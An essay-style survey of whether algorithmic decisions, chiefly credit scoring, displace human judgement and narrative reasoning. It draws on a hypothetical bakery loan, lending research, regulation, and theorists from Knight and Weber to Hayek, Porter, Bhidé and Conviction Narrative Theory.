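# Whether algorithmic decisions displace human judgement, narrative reasoning and attention to what models leave out

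## What algorithmic decisions are said to displace

An algorithmic decision is one that an organisation makes by applying a fixed procedure to recorded data, or that a person makes based on such a procedure's output. The procedure may be a simple formula that adds up points from a form, or a machine-learning model, which derives its weights from thousands of past cases. Banks use such procedures to grant or refuse credit, courts to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, hospitals to read scans, and public agencies to decide who should receive a benefit.

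In lending, the change is decades old. Liberti and Petersen (2018), in *Information*, a survey of research on finance, describe how American mortgage and consumer credit went from a local business run on personal contact in the 1950s to a national business run on numbers, with wider and arguably cheaper credit for the middle class. Critics think this change displaced the weighing of each case on its particulars, the habit of asking how a situation came about, and attention to whatever no data set contains. Whether they are right depends a good deal on what they mean, and a single loan application is enough to distinguish most of the possible meanings.

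### One application, decided twice

Suppose the owner of a nine-year-old bakery asks a bank for $120,000 to fit out a larger kitchen. Her operating cash flow (roughly, what the business earns before interest, tax and depreciation) fell from $70,000 to $52,000 last year. With the new loan, she would owe $50,000 a year in principal and interest on all her debts.

In one version, a program scores her application using figures from her form and a credit bureau. It gives her 20 points for nine years of trading, 25 for a clean repayment record, 5 for cash flow that barely covers the debt payments, and none for income that has dropped by more than a fifth. Her total of 50 is below the bank's cut-off of 60, so a refusal goes out within a minute. On the previous year's accounts, she would have received 20 points for debt cover and 15 for steady income, bringing her total to 80.

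Bankers call this automated underwriting, and most US banks did not use it for small business loans in 2022. The *Small Business Lending Survey* (2024), conducted that year by the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, a US bank regulator, found that 46 percent of large banks and 9 percent of small ones used a credit-scoring model to automate lending decisions. Among large banks, 28 percent would let the model approve a loan of $25,000, 11 percent a loan of $250,000, and 1 percent a loan of $1 million or more.

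A bank can also use the same program as decision support, where the system recommends and a person formally decides. A loan officer then sees the 50 on screen with a recommendation to refuse, and signs the letter. If the officer lends anyway, that is an override, meaning a human decision that departs from the model's recommendation.

If the officer starts from the accounts instead of the score, she reads them, drives to the bakery and asks why income fell. The owner explains that the city dug up her street from March to September and that passing trade vanished. The bank makes the loan after the officer confirms the dates with the city, sees that takings in November and December were back at the old level, and learns that a café nearby has started buying its bread wholesale.

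The officer used judgement and narrative reasoning, which people often confuse with each other and with intuition. Judgement is weighing the particulars of a case, including deciding which ones matter, without a rule that fixes the answer. The officer had to decide for herself that roadworks mattered and a shabby shopfront did not. Narrative reasoning is deciding by building a causal account, ordered in time, of how a situation arose and where it may lead. She reasoned that customers left when the street closed and came back when it reopened, so next year should look more like the year before last. Intuition is a judgement reached quickly by recognising a pattern, without steps the person can report. The officer would have been relying on intuition if she had felt within two minutes of walking in that the business was sound, but could not say why.

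Unlike a feeling, a causal account contains specific claims that someone can test. If takings had stayed low after September, the roadworks explanation would have been wrong or incomplete. But narrative can also mislead, because a fluent owner can tell a convincing story about a failing business.

American policy has recently moved some way from the scored version towards the other. The Small Business Administration (SBA) guarantees loans that private lenders make to small firms under its 7(a) programme. In February 2026 it announced in *Sunset of SBSS Score for 7(a) Small Loans* (2026) that from 1 March it would stop using a FICO business credit score to screen 7(a) loans of up to $350,000. Lenders may still use a scoring model to analyse an applicant's credit history, but to establish that an operating business can repay, they must examine two months of its bank activity and show, from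 past accounts or projections, that its cash flow is at least 1.10 times its debt payments. An SBA official, Dianna Seaborn, told lenders on a call that "you cannot satisfy repayment ability with a score", according to a summary in the trade newsletter Coleman Report, *SBA 7(a) Connect Call Recap*.

The baker fails this test on last year's accounts, with a ratio of 1.04. She passes on a projection that her cash flow will return to $55,000 within a year of the loan. The lender must support that projection with assumptions, so it can take the reopened street into account. But a ratio with a fixed threshold is also a formula, so the change has not replaced formula with judgement. Under the SBA notice, a lender meets the repayment requirement once it has calculated an acceptable ratio and checked the bank statements.

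### Hard and soft information

Banking researchers distinguish the two versions of the loan by the kind of information each uses. Hard information is anything that someone can record and a third party can check, such as a credit score or last year's sales. Soft information, such as a loan officer's impression of an owner's honesty, is difficult to record and check in this way. Liberti and Petersen point out that an officer can rate a borrower's honesty at 3, but the rating becomes hard information only if everyone who reads it takes it to mean the same thing. Soft information also includes who gathered it and in what circumstances.

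The line between hard and soft information is blurred. An officer can read a business plan and give it a grade, which makes the information harder but loses some detail. Conversely, the FDIC notes that the hard figures in a financial statement may mean little to someone who does not know the industry. In the bakery example, the street closure is hard information once somebody has asked about it, since the city has the dates on record, but the bank could not have listed that question beforehand. Liberti and Petersen treat it as a mark of soft information that the collector often does not know what she will find, or why it might be useful, until she has found it.

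Much of what the officer contributes comes from making inquiries, and only some from forming impressions. This matters to the dispute because a bank could in principle keep the inquiries and use a formula for the final weighing.

Condensing a case into a score always discards information. Liberti and Petersen cite historical work by Carruthers and Cohen on the early American credit bureaus, which sold merchants a book of ratings and, for an extra fee, let them read the detailed reports in the office. The reports predicted business failures better than the ratings did. But no lending committee can read everything about everyone, and Liberti and Petersen write that more information is better only when it costs nothing to process.

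### What a model can leave out

An unmodelled factor affects the outcome but is absent from a model's inputs, its assumptions or the past data behind it. A factor can be missing in two different ways, and the arguments about each differ.

Sometimes a relevant fact has no input field. The bakery's street was closed, but the form had no box for street closures, so the program treated a firm with a temporary problem exactly as it would have treated a firm in decline. The bank could add a box, but it would then need others for floods, illness, a partner's divorce and a fire next door. Most would stay empty, and few of these events would appear often enough in past loans for anyone to estimate a weight. Such omissions make the score too low for the baker and too high for some other applicant whose healthy accounts don't show that a customer is leaving, so over thousands of loans a decent model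 can still be about right on average.

In other cases, the world changes in a way that past data do not reflect. Suppose the large offices near the bakery close for good and the commuters stop coming. Every field on the form may be correct, but the bank estimated its points from years when commuters bought bread, so a score that used to correspond to a 4 percent chance of default may now correspond to 15 percent. These mistakes do not cancel out, because the same change affects every shop in the district, and every bank that estimated its points from those years, at the same time and in the same direction. Critics make roughly this charge about the years before the 2008 financial crisis.

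A human officer has a fair chance of catching the street closure, since she can ask about it. The emptying offices are harder to catch, because her experience comes from the same past as the bank's data, and one visit to one bakery may tell her little about a district. If she hears the same odd explanation from a third shopkeeper in a month, she might begin to wonder. Whether people do notice such things is an empirical question.

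### Risk and uncertainty

The example of the missing commuters rests on a distinction that the American economist Frank Knight drew in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921). He reserved the word "risk" for situations in which the distribution of outcomes across a group of cases is known, by calculation or from past statistics. He used "uncertainty" for situations in which it is not known, usually because the case is too unlike others to be grouped with them.

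A bank lends to 10,000 borrowers with similar scores, and 4 in 100 such borrowers have defaulted in every year on record. The bank does not know which 400 will default this time, but it can build 400 losses into the interest rate and treat them as a cost of business. This is a case of risk, which grouping the borrowers largely removes. There are no such odds on whether a particular district will recover from losing its offices, and Knight considered the exercise of judgement about the future course of events the best example of uncertainty.

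The baker belongs to both categories, depending on how one describes her. She is one of thousands of owners of nine-year-old firms with clean records, but the only one whose street was closed for seven months and who picked up a wholesale customer. Statistics cannot determine which description to use, and a lender who relies on a score has already chosen the first. The odds attached to the score are also reliable only to the extent that next year's borrowers resemble last year's.

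Knight is hard to cite in support of leaving uncertain decisions to instinct. He remarked that people accept a hunch as a valid reason to act even when they can name no basis for it, and that the ordinary person has little sense of what his own opinions are worth. He allowed that one can group a person's past judgements and look for regularity in them, though only within narrow limits, which in effect proposes keeping a track record for the loan officer as well as for the model. The distinction between risk and uncertainty matters in institutions that decide thousands of cases, but Knight thought that someone facing a single isolated case behaves the same way under both, turning an opinion into rough odds.

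Radical uncertainty is a stronger condition, in which people cannot list all the possible outcomes or give them probabilities. Knight described something close to it when he wrote of occurrences so revolutionary and unexpected that he hesitated to call a failure to foresee them an error of judgement. Such an event is evidence against models only if someone working without one would have done better.

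### Three senses of displacement

When critics complain that algorithmic decisions displace judgement, they may mean any of three things, and each calls for its own evidence.

**Substitution** means that the system takes over the decision. One can detect it by checking who can change an outcome before it takes effect, and whether anyone reviews it. The UK's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* (2025) writes this test into law by defining a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Draft guidance from the British data-protection regulator, ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), says the reviewer must have the authority and discretion to alter the result, understand the system's limits, and take the relevant data into account, in every case. Occasional spot checks or having designed the system are not enough. Rules from California's privacy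 regulator, the CPPA, likewise cover technology that replaces or "substantially" replaces human decision-making. The law firm Faegre Drinker's *CPPA Approves Regulations on Automated Decisionmaking Technology* quotes the state's test, which requires a human reviewer to know how to interpret the output, examine it along with any other relevant information, and have authority to change the decision. Such rules are one form of human oversight, in which a person monitors an automated system and can correct or stop it.

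**Crowding out** is harder to see because the officer still makes the decision, even though she has stopped visiting bakeries. One cause may be automation bias, which is following an automated output instead of doing one's own checking. Another may be a manager who allows only ten minutes per file now that there is a score. Evidence of crowding out would be a fall in inquiry after the system arrives, with fewer visits, fewer questions and, above all, fewer discoveries when a decisive fact lies outside the score. A low rate of overrides proves little, since an officer who investigates thoroughly and agrees with the model produces the same record as one who never investigates. Spending less time on each file is also ambiguous. Liberti and Petersen report a randomised trial by Paravisini and Schoar in which credit scores cut the time that lending committees spent on each small-business file.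 That could reflect crowding out or less wasted effort on easy cases.

With **erosion**, people lose the ability to judge, whether or not their work still calls for it. Testing for this requires taking the score away and comparing the officer's performance with her own earlier performance or with that of similar officers who never had a score. Watching her work with the system running doesn't show whether she has lost the ability.

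Much of the evidence cited does not meet these tests. The FDIC survey found that decision-makers meet the applicant at 89 percent of small banks and 39 percent of large ones, and that 81 percent of small banks but only 44 percent of large ones consider the loan officer's assessment for most or all loans of $25,000. About 1,300 banks replied (FDIC, 2024), so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. But the survey compares different banks at a single point in time. Scoring might have led large banks to meet fewer applicants, or they might use scores because they would not have met the applicants anyway. The FDIC says that automated underwriting may restrict credit for firms with thin or bad credit histories, but only if it "displaces rather than supplements" traditional lending.

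### Whether displacement is a loss

Suppose an algorithm completely replaces human judgement at the baker's bank, and that defaults fall while more sound firms get loans. The bank's decisions have improved, so showing that an algorithm displaces judgement does not settle whether that displacement is a loss.

Research on loan officers is mixed, so the value of their judgement cannot be assumed. *Making Sense of Soft Information*, a study of lending at a large American credit union, describes one strand of work in which soft information improves loan decisions and another in which the biases of the people who interpret it spoil the benefit. Liberti and Petersen's survey collects studies in which officers' discretion does not improve the quality of lending. In one of these, by Degryse and colleagues, soft information helped to predict defaults beyond what public accounts could, but the officers'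 discretionary actions did not help to predict them. Incentives may be part of the explanation, since officers lend the bank's money and not their own.

Scoring does not entirely remove the problem. Berg, Puri and Rocholl, whom Liberti and Petersen cite, found loan officers entering new values into their bank's scoring system until it approved the loan. Critics worry most about good borrowers who look bad on paper. Liberti and Petersen call the evidence on these borrowers mixed, since some small firms lose their lender when banks merge, but other small banks may lend to them instead.

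Besides accuracy, a person can lose the chance to explain their circumstances. The baker who is refused within a minute cannot mention the roadworks before the decision is made. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* treats this as a separate matter by requiring that anyone subject to a significant, solely automated decision be able to make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Someone could want these safeguards even if they thought the formula more accurate than any loan officer.

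People who debate algorithmic decisions and human judgement hold four main views. The first is that calculation crowds out judgement, because once people have a number they stop asking what it leaves out, and institutions stop rewarding those who ask. A second, related view is that decisions under real uncertainty need narrative, because when the odds can't be calculated, only a causal account can guide action. The third view opposes both, holding that formulas should usually replace judgement because people weigh evidence inconsistently and their exceptions do more harm than good. The fourth, popular with regulators, is that a person and a model can combine their strengths, with the model supplying consistency and the person catching what it omits.

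## The view that calculation crowds out judgement

Long before banks had computers, social theorists argued that relying on numbers displaces judgement. They wrote about government offices, planned economies and dams, and some thought the benefits of calculation justified the loss of judgement. Critics of algorithms have adopted most of their arguments, sometimes without their reservations.

### Offices that run on rules

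Early in the twentieth century, the German sociologist Max Weber described the modern office in an account reprinted in the anthology *The Anthropology of the State*. Trained officials work from written files and follow general rules, which an agency sets for the matters under its authority instead of issuing a separate command for each case. Officials owe their loyalty to the purpose of the office, whoever runs it. Weber thought such an office came closer to perfection the more completely it excluded love, hatred and every other feeling that nobody can calculate.

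He called decisions of this kind formally rational, meaning that they follow calculable rules that apply to everyone alike. A decision is substantively rational if it serves some value, such as need or fairness, and a decision can be one without the other. A points system for loans is formally rational because the baker gets 5 points for thin debt cover whether or not the branch manager likes her.

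Weber saw a gain in this as well as a loss. He contrasted government by rule with patrimonial government, in which a ruler hands out privileges and favours one by one. Someone with no connections at court has good reason to prefer the rules. Weber was also describing a pure type, which real clerks may follow closely or hardly at all. According to the encyclopedia entry *Weberian Bureaucracy* (2021), Weber's readers, rather than Weber himself, used his model as a synonym for traditional bureaucracy.

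### What never reaches the centre

An office that works from files can act only on what the files contain. Hayek (1945) used this limit to argue against central economic planning in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*. He distinguished scientific knowledge, which consists of general rules, from knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place". A shipper makes a living by knowing which tramp steamers are about to sail half empty, and an estate agent by knowing about short-lived opportunities. Turning such knowledge into statistics for a central board means lumping together things that differ in location or quality, and the decision may depend on those differences. Hayek concluded that the planner must find a way to leave such decisions to the "man on the spot".

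Hayek also argued that economic totals look steady because people adjust every day to things they did not know the day before, as when one supplier steps in after another fails. Statisticians were inclined to credit the law of large numbers, by which many small random changes cancel out. If Hayek was right, a bank's default statistics from years when loan officers rescheduled payments and rang late customers partly reflect the officers' work, and may be a poor guide to what happens once the officers have gone. This extends his argument to a case he did not discuss, and someone would have to check it against loan records.

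Hayek objected to a distant authority making decisions, but not to compressing information for the people who make them. He admired prices because they do this in a single number. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and thousands of users economise without knowing whether a mine has closed or someone has found a new use for the metal. A credit score works somewhat like a price if head office sends it to a loan officer who remains free to lend, but a cut-off of 60 that she cannot change is closer to central planning.

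### Why officials take up numbers

Hayek does not explain why people with local knowledge would stop relying on it. The historian Theodore Porter found an answer in the American engineers who planned canals and dams, whom he discussed in *Trust in Numbers* (1995), a book he revisited in an essay 25 years later. The engineers had definite ideas about which waterways suited such projects, and they settled their plans through political negotiation. When the government began building on a much larger scale under the New Deal of the 1930s, critics and competitors challenged them. The engineers replied that their decisions were all based on calculating costs and benefits, a claim Porter calls a pose. Opponents then held them to that standard in hearings and lawsuits, so the engineers had to turn makeshift sums into formal procedures. People soon held up those procedures as a model of rational planning.

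On this account, officials start using numbers because outsiders distrust officials, and only later come to believe in the method. Porter thinks that once the engineers had adopted the calculation, they could not abandon it. That is probably too strong as a general rule, since the SBA dropped its business credit score in 2026, though it replaced the score with another calculation, the cash-flow ratio.

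Porter (1996), in *Culture of Objectivity*, adds that tacit knowledge, which people cannot fully spell out, works best within close-knit groups, while explicit and impersonal methods suit larger publics. *In Numbers We Trust*, Jerome Ravetz's review of Porter's book in Issues in Science and Technology, highlights the example of high-energy physicists, who depend on highly disciplined technical work but judge one another's claims largely by what they know of one another. If this is right, a loan officer whose manager has worked beside her for fifteen years can say that she went to the bakery and it looked sound, but an officer whose files go to an auditor in another city will want written evidence.

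James C. Scott's *Seeing Like a State* (1998) describes how simplified records change the things that officials record. Foresters in eighteenth- and nineteenth-century Germany learned to measure a forest by its units of timber, then planted forests that were easier to measure, with a single species in even rows. The plantations did well at first but later sickened, because the foresters had cleared away much of what had kept the old forests healthy. Scott uses the Greek word *metis* for the practical know-how that people gain by doing a job, which planners discard when they impose order. Something similar could happen in lending. A baker who learns how a lender's scoring system works might put off repairing an oven to keep her debt cover above the threshold, and her score would then improve as her business got worse.

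### Deciding, choosing and reckoning

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist, objected to computers making important decisions even if they had all the relevant knowledge. According to Just Tech's *Computer Power and Human Reason*, a summary of his 1976 book of that name, he distinguished deciding, a computation that a programmer can ultimately automate, from choosing, which comes from judgement and can take in non-mathematical things such as emotions. He thought AI might be possible, but that computers would always lack compassion and wisdom. Weizenbaum took up a contrast drawn by the philosopher Hannah Arendt, who wrote that the planners of the Vietnam War calculated and did not judge.

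Showing that a program predicts accurately does not refute Weizenbaum, because he objects to what the program lacks. But it is hard to say where deciding stops and choosing starts. The baker's bank computes her chance of default, while whoever set the cut-off at 60 chose how many defaults the bank should accept in order to keep small shops open. So the bank still exercises judgement about its borrowers, but the person who exercises it has never met the baker and makes one choice for all borrowers.

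Moser, den Hond and Lindebaum (2021), in *Morality in the Age of Artificially Intelligent Algorithms*, make a related argument about machine learning. They follow the philosopher John Dewey, for whom judgement means examining a troubled situation, imagining where each course of action would lead, and choosing what would improve matters. They contrast this with "reckoning", Brian Cantwell Smith's term for the rule-driven processing of data. The two differ most in when people decide what counts as a good outcome. Dewey thought that people form this standard while judging, and that applying a standard from outside is not judgement. While looking into the bakery's accounts, an officer might come to think that the bank ought to care whether a street keeps its shops through seven months of roadworks. But someone has to set a scoring program's target, such as no default within two years, before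 it can score any applicants.

This makes them sceptical of "responsible AI", the effort to build human values into algorithms. To build in a value, a designer must turn it into a fixed requirement that a computer can process. Moser and colleagues say this turns the value into more reckoning, a process they call ontological assimilation. One proposal they consider would settle the moral dilemmas of self-driving cars by surveying the public's preferences, which in their view reduces judgement to a popular vote.

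The weakest part of the essay is its forecast that reckoning may eventually replace judgement. The essay argues this from an asymmetry, that judgement can include reckoning but reckoning excludes judgement, and the conclusion does not follow. A spreadsheet contains no judgement, but an accountant can use one for thirty years without losing hers. Whether people do lose their judgement is an empirical question, and the essay's examples are slight. It mentions people who let a wearable device define their health, and children who learned from voice assistants to give orders in a tone their parents found rude.

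The contrast they draw between countries in the Covid-19 pandemic is less clear than it looks. Some countries, they say, kept questioning the data, while others let facts, such as changes in the virus's reproduction number, determine their measures. But Porter points out that rules for registering deaths differed from town to town, and that in complex science researchers often need a model to fix the values of the data. Epidemiologists had therefore used a good deal of judgement before ministers saw any figures.

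The view that calculation crowds out judgement is stronger when it doesn't depend on algorithms making mistakes. Den Hond and Moser, in *Morality and Artificially Intelligent Algorithms*, argue that even error-free and unbiased output can change morality, because people's decisions shape their norms as well as follow from them. If they are right, making a model more accurate would not remove the concern.

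### Bhidé on central control by model

Amar Bhidé, a business professor and former trader, applied Hayek's argument to finance. His *Harvard Business Review* article *The judgment deficit* (Bhidé, 2010) set out the core of his book *A Call for Judgment*, published the same year. The IBM Center for The Business of Government (2010) quotes his claim that statistical models and algorithms had become "a new form of centralized control", replacing autocrats, committees and rule books.

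The Naked Capitalism blog post *Amar Bhide on the Stalinization of Finance* reprints long extracts from the article. Bhidé describes an older kind of mortgage lending, in which a local banker considered the applicant, their employer, the house and the neighbourhood, and judged how far the future would resemble the past. Because she stayed in touch after making the loan, she could adjust the terms if things went wrong. By 2004, some 53,000 brokerage firms originated 68 percent of American home loans. The brokers mainly helped people fill in forms, while a few distant specialists built the models that determined who got a mortgage. Investors then bought bundles of these loans without looking at the borrowers either.

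Bhidé worries mainly that mistakes spread. He admits that local lenders can follow the crowd, for instance by all accepting lower down payments. But many separate people have to make that mistake together, whereas under central control "a few errant lending models" or a couple of chief executives who don't grasp the risks are enough. The emptying offices around the bakery pose the same problem.

He still recommends models for a first pass through thousands of job applications and for exposing false stereotypes. As the IBM Center reports, he thinks computer controls work best on physical processes that engineers can shield from outside disturbance and correct using measured results. They also suit problems like chess, which have vast possibilities but exact rules. He prefers human judgement where outcomes are ambiguous and possibilities open-ended. By these tests lending falls somewhere in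 between, because a bank eventually learns who repaid, but nobody can shield a borrower, such as a bakery, from disruptions like roadworks.

The IBM Center objects that modern data analysis makes it more feasible to collect scattered knowledge centrally than it was in 1945. A bank that sees a shop's card takings every day might notice a fall in trade before a loan officer did. But the bank would still have to ask someone why the takings fell, so Hayek's argument holds in a narrower form.

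The broker figures show that most lenders no longer dealt with borrowers directly, but not that models caused this. Brokers earned money from loan volume and investors wanted mortgages to buy, which could also explain the change. Mortgage data allow a closer test of Bhidé's account. The statistician Cosma Shalizi has also objected to it.

### How the crowding out is supposed to work

These authors each supply part of a mechanism. Put in order, and applied to a loan officer, it runs as follows:

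1. The officer learns something relevant that has no place in the file.
2. When an auditor or a court questions her decision, she can point to the file but not to what she learned, so she cannot defend acting on it.
3. If she makes an exception and the borrower defaults, she takes the blame, so she stops using what she cannot defend.
4. Visits take time, and now they change nothing, so she stops making them. Her employer stops paying for them.

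Soft information stays out of the file almost by definition. How much it would improve decisions is an empirical question.

Institutions differ in whether they let people defend a decision with unrecorded knowledge. The physicists Porter describes accept a colleague's word, and courts hear witnesses. A bank could decide to accept a signed memo describing a visit as a good reason. This step from calculation to lost judgement would then no longer follow, even if the bank kept the same model.

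Some evidence goes against the claim that people stop using what they cannot defend. Jemielniak, in *The Optimization Trap* (2026), a critique of AI in organisations, concedes that professionals often do something other than comply. He cites research by Angèle Christin on journalism and criminal justice, in which professionals criticised the algorithm, buffered themselves from it, or kept their actual work partly separate from it. The loan officers who re-entered values until the scoring system approved a loan were not complying either. In such cases people still use discretion, but out of sight. This is hardly what defenders of discretion want, because nobody can tell a good exception from a favour.

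The last link, from not using information to no longer collecting it, is also an empirical claim. It is plausible where information takes a lot of time to collect, since an officer will give up a half-day drive sooner than a chat with a customer at the counter. A related worry concerns knowledge that staff share among themselves. Texas McCombs' *Being Smart About Smart Tech* describes an article in which Sirkka Jarvenpaa and Liisa Välikangas ask whether smart technology makes organisations less intelligent, in the sense that they lose the routines and tricks of the trade that colleagues pass on by word of mouth.

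If the whole chain holds in some bank, the bank may have trouble noticing, because its records will show which borrowers defaulted but almost never which rejected applicants, like the baker, would have repaid. The bank could find out by lending to a random sample of the applicants it would normally refuse, though it would have to accept losing some money on them.

### What discretion was like before

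The engineers Porter describes negotiated with politicians over dams, so the judgement that calculation displaced was partly political bargaining. Weber wrote that when parties help choose officials, instead of leaving the choice to impersonal appointment, they tend to give decisive weight to what a candidate has done for the party boss and little to technical competence.

In the Triple Canopy interview *The Greatest Number*, Porter describes a less corrupt form of the problem, which can arise without ill will or self-dealing. People with discretion may respond to the suffering of those near them and fail to distribute resources rationally, which is especially bad for people seen as different. In the bakery example, the officer drove out and asked a question. She might not have made the trip for an applicant whose name she found hard to pronounce or whose part of town she disliked, and the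 bank would have had no record of the unasked question.

This weakens any argument that treats a decline in discretion as a loss in itself. A rule that stops the officer from helping the baker also stops her from helping her cousin, and whether the public gains overall depends on how often each would have happened. Weber and Porter give reasons to expect favouritism but don't measure how common it was. The argument also doesn't require getting rid of discretion, as Porter thinks it quite possible for professional discretion to temper the rules.

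### Jemielniak and Przegalinska

Two researchers at Kozminski University in Warsaw argued over this choice of baseline in 2026. Jemielniak grants that AI can improve prediction, speed and consistency, but complains that organisations mistake success at a narrow task for good decision-making. A rational decision, in his sense, also requires noticing when the usual categories no longer fit, reframing the problem, and asking whether the goal is worth pursuing.

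Jemielniak describes four ways in which AI undermines these capacities. The first is proxy optimisation, where an organisation replaces a goal it cannot measure with a target it can. He cites a study by Obermeyer and colleagues of an American healthcare algorithm that used the cost of patients' past care to estimate their need for extra help. Hospitals and insurers had spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the algorithm underestimated Black patients' needs. The second is decontextualisation, or removing the particulars of a case. His example, from Virginia Eubanks's research on American welfare, is an intake system that required a fixed address, which a homeless applicant might not have. The third is automation bias. The fourth is the loss of what he calls reflexive judgement, the habit of asking whether a target is still the right one, which he says precise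 answers discourage.

Przegalinska, in *Rationality, Augmentation, and the Limits of Critique* (2026), accepts that all four problems are real, but her main objection is that Jemielniak compares AI with an idealised human organisation. Researchers have documented for decades how organisations correct small errors without questioning their aims. She cites Diane Vaughan's study of how routine and institutional culture kept people from recognising that something was going wrong before the Challenger space shuttle disaster. She also objects that a collection of failures cannot support a general claim about a technology, since expert panels and legal systems fail too. She sees the healthcare case as a reason to choose better proxies and audit them.

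Jemielniak and Przegalinska also disagree about Herbert Simon, the economist who introduced bounded rationality, the idea that people decide with limited information, time and computing power. Jemielniak uses Simon to argue that good judgement is more than optimisation. Przegalinska replies that Simon helped found AI research and meant his theory to cover machines as well as people. *Making Choices Rational*, by Meyer and Werner, argues that Simon never questioned the premise of rationality, which complicates both readings. These arguments about Simon cannot show whether a welfare office makes better or worse decisions after it starts using an algorithm.

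Przegalinska is right about the baseline, and the healthcare case gives her more support than she draws from it. Because the algorithm applied one rule to everyone and left scores to compare, outsiders could show that it was unfair. It would have been much harder to show this for hundreds of doctors, each deciding privately who needed help. But her positive case depends heavily on design guidelines and on what well-designed systems can do. Guidelines are weak evidence about the systems organisations have installed, and anyone can explain away a failure by saying that the design was poor.

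She calls the evidence on whether organisations learn better with algorithms "genuinely mixed". A comparison of the same organisation before and after it adopted an algorithm would help most, but neither article reports one. A clerk with a paper form might have refused the homeless applicant for the same missing address, or might have written "none" and carried on. To judge what the program changed, one would need to know how often clerks used to do each.

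## The view that uncertain decisions need narrative

Weber, Hayek and Porter wrote about what organisations do with knowledge. Other writers, mostly psychologists and economists, write about how people think. They argue that when nobody can calculate the odds, people can decide only by working out a story of what has happened and what may happen next. If they are right, an organisation that removes the story from such a decision leaves its staff with no way to decide, however good its numbers are.

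### Stories and verdicts

In *Actual Minds, Possible Worlds* (1986), the psychologist Jerome Bruner distinguished two modes of thought. The paradigmatic mode, used in logic and science, looks for general truths and tests them by proof or evidence. The narrative mode deals with what particular people wanted, did and suffered, and its stories persuade by being lifelike. Bruner thought that neither mode could replace the other. The default rate for nine-year-old firms comes from paradigmatic thinking, while the explanation that roadworks drove away the baker's customers is a narrative. OnFiction's blog post *juries and stories* (2011) applies Bruner's distinction to trials, where only a story can make clear what someone did to whom and with what intentions.

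Trials are also where psychologists first tested the idea in detail. Witnesses give evidence in a jumbled order, with gaps, and the meaning of one statement often depends on several others. Pennington and Hastie (1987), in *Explanation-Based Decision Making*, proposed that jurors build a story from the evidence and from what they know about similar events. They then learn the possible verdicts from the judge and choose the one that best fits their story. A juror is confident if the story is complete, consistent and plausible, and if no other story is as good.

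In an earlier memory test, mock jurors were more likely to say they recognised sentences that belonged to the story behind their verdict, including sentences that nobody had read to them. But they might have reached a verdict first and made up the story afterwards. To test this, Pennington and Hastie played 130 students a recorded summary of a real murder trial, with 50 statements for the prosecution followed by 50 for the defence. Some students heard a side's statements in the order the events happened, and others heard the same statements in the order witnesses gave them.

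When only the prosecution's evidence followed the order of events, 78 percent of the students voted to convict, compared with 31 percent when only the defence's did. The rate was 59 percent when both sides' evidence followed the order of events and 63 percent when both followed the order of witnesses. Every group heard the same hundred statements, so making one side's story easier to build must have changed the verdicts. The result is good evidence that stories influence decisions, but the order of the statements had no bearing on whether the defendant was guilty.

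Later evidence is also mixed. In *What's the story?* (Hastie, 2008), 20 students thought aloud about whether a company should pay punitive damages, and 15 relied mainly on a chronological summary. Seven asked, unprompted, whether the harm would have happened if the company had acted differently, for instance by hiring more guards at a shopping mall. This is a sensible test of cause, and a story makes it easy to apply. But only one of the 20 considered every element that the judge's instructions required.

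### "What is going on here?"

In *Radical Uncertainty* (2020), the economists John Kay and Mervyn King, a former governor of the Bank of England, discuss decisions whose outcomes, unlike a jury's possible verdicts, nobody can list in advance. *Conviction Narrative Theory* (Johnson, Bilovich and Tuckett, 2022) opens with one of Kay and King's examples, the invention of the wheel. Nobody could have given it a probability beforehand, because identifying the event would have meant inventing the wheel.

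Kay and King recommend starting with the question "what is going on here?", because the answer determines which facts count as evidence and which past cases are comparable. A lender cannot use a default rate until it has decided whether the baker runs a failing shop or a sound shop on a closed street. Kay and King suggest forming a "reference narrative", a realistic account of how one expects things to go, and then inviting others to challenge it. They accept the use of probabilities where frequencies are stable, as in life insurance.

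Some researchers doubt that radical uncertainty exists. They think uncertainty is a matter of degree, and that people with little evidence rely more on their prior probabilities. Johnson, Bilovich and Tuckett reply in *Narratives, Probabilities, and the Currency of Thought* that people may produce such probabilities if pressed, but would improvise them, and the numbers would have little to do with how they behave. That may be true as psychology, but it is less help to a lender, who has to set an interest rate for the baker, because any rate she chooses implies something about the odds.

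### From a story to a decision

Conviction Narrative Theory, which Tuckett and several colleagues developed, is an attempt to explain how people get from answering Kay and King's question to acting, a step the question itself doesn't explain.

The standard theory of choice combines the probability of each outcome with its utility, meaning how good or bad it would be. Johnson and colleagues give the example of a burglar who thinks he has a 20 percent chance of being caught, which he rates at −8, and an 80 percent chance of getting away, which he rates at +3. His expected utility is 0.2 × (−8) + 0.8 × 3 = +0.8, so he breaks in. Under radical uncertainty he would have no such probabilities, and he might have no single scale for comparing prison with money. Johnson and colleagues' theory replaces the probabilities with a narrative and the utilities with an emotion.

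Tuckett and Nikolic (2017), in *The role of conviction and narrative in decision-making under radical uncertainty*, illustrate this view with the fund manager Tristan Cooper. His computer system had flagged a construction company worth about €2 billion, whose share price had fallen after a subsidiary disclosed accounting irregularities. Cooper had to decide whether to buy shares.

Cooper built his narrative partly from one of the search rules that fund managers use, which was to look for shares hit by rumours that might be exaggerated. The rule contains a causal claim, that a price depressed by a scare will recover. In this theory, a narrative can hold four kinds of information: what causes what, in what order things happen, what the situation resembles, and what is good or bad about it.

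Cooper then used the narrative to explain the facts. Either the irregularity was a past mistake or the company had a continuing problem, and he visited its chief financial officer to get a sense of the man. He came away with an explanation he considered very decent. Johnson and colleagues think people choose between explanations using rules of thumb, such as preferring a simple one, and that the chosen explanation then feels right.

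He then imagined what would happen next. Writing off €60 million would wreck one year's earnings, but the company could afford it, and the price would rise once other investors realised this. According to the theory, people usually imagine one future for each option rather than averaging over several.

The imagined future produces a feeling, such as excitement or anxiety, that draws a person towards an option or away from it. A fund manager must also stay convinced of a choice for months. When the company revealed a second irregularity, of about €50 million, Cooper calculated that it hardly mattered. But the shares had fallen 14 percent and he saw people he knew selling, so he sold too. The shares later recovered and did very well. Tuckett and Nikolic distinguish an integrated state of mind, in which people hold to a story while looking out for evidence against it, from a divided one, in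 which they shut that evidence out.

Finally, people share their stories to justify a decision or to win support. The theory's claim that narrative thinking mostly works depends on this step. If stories that lead to good results spread further than others, people will inherit better stories than they could have invented.

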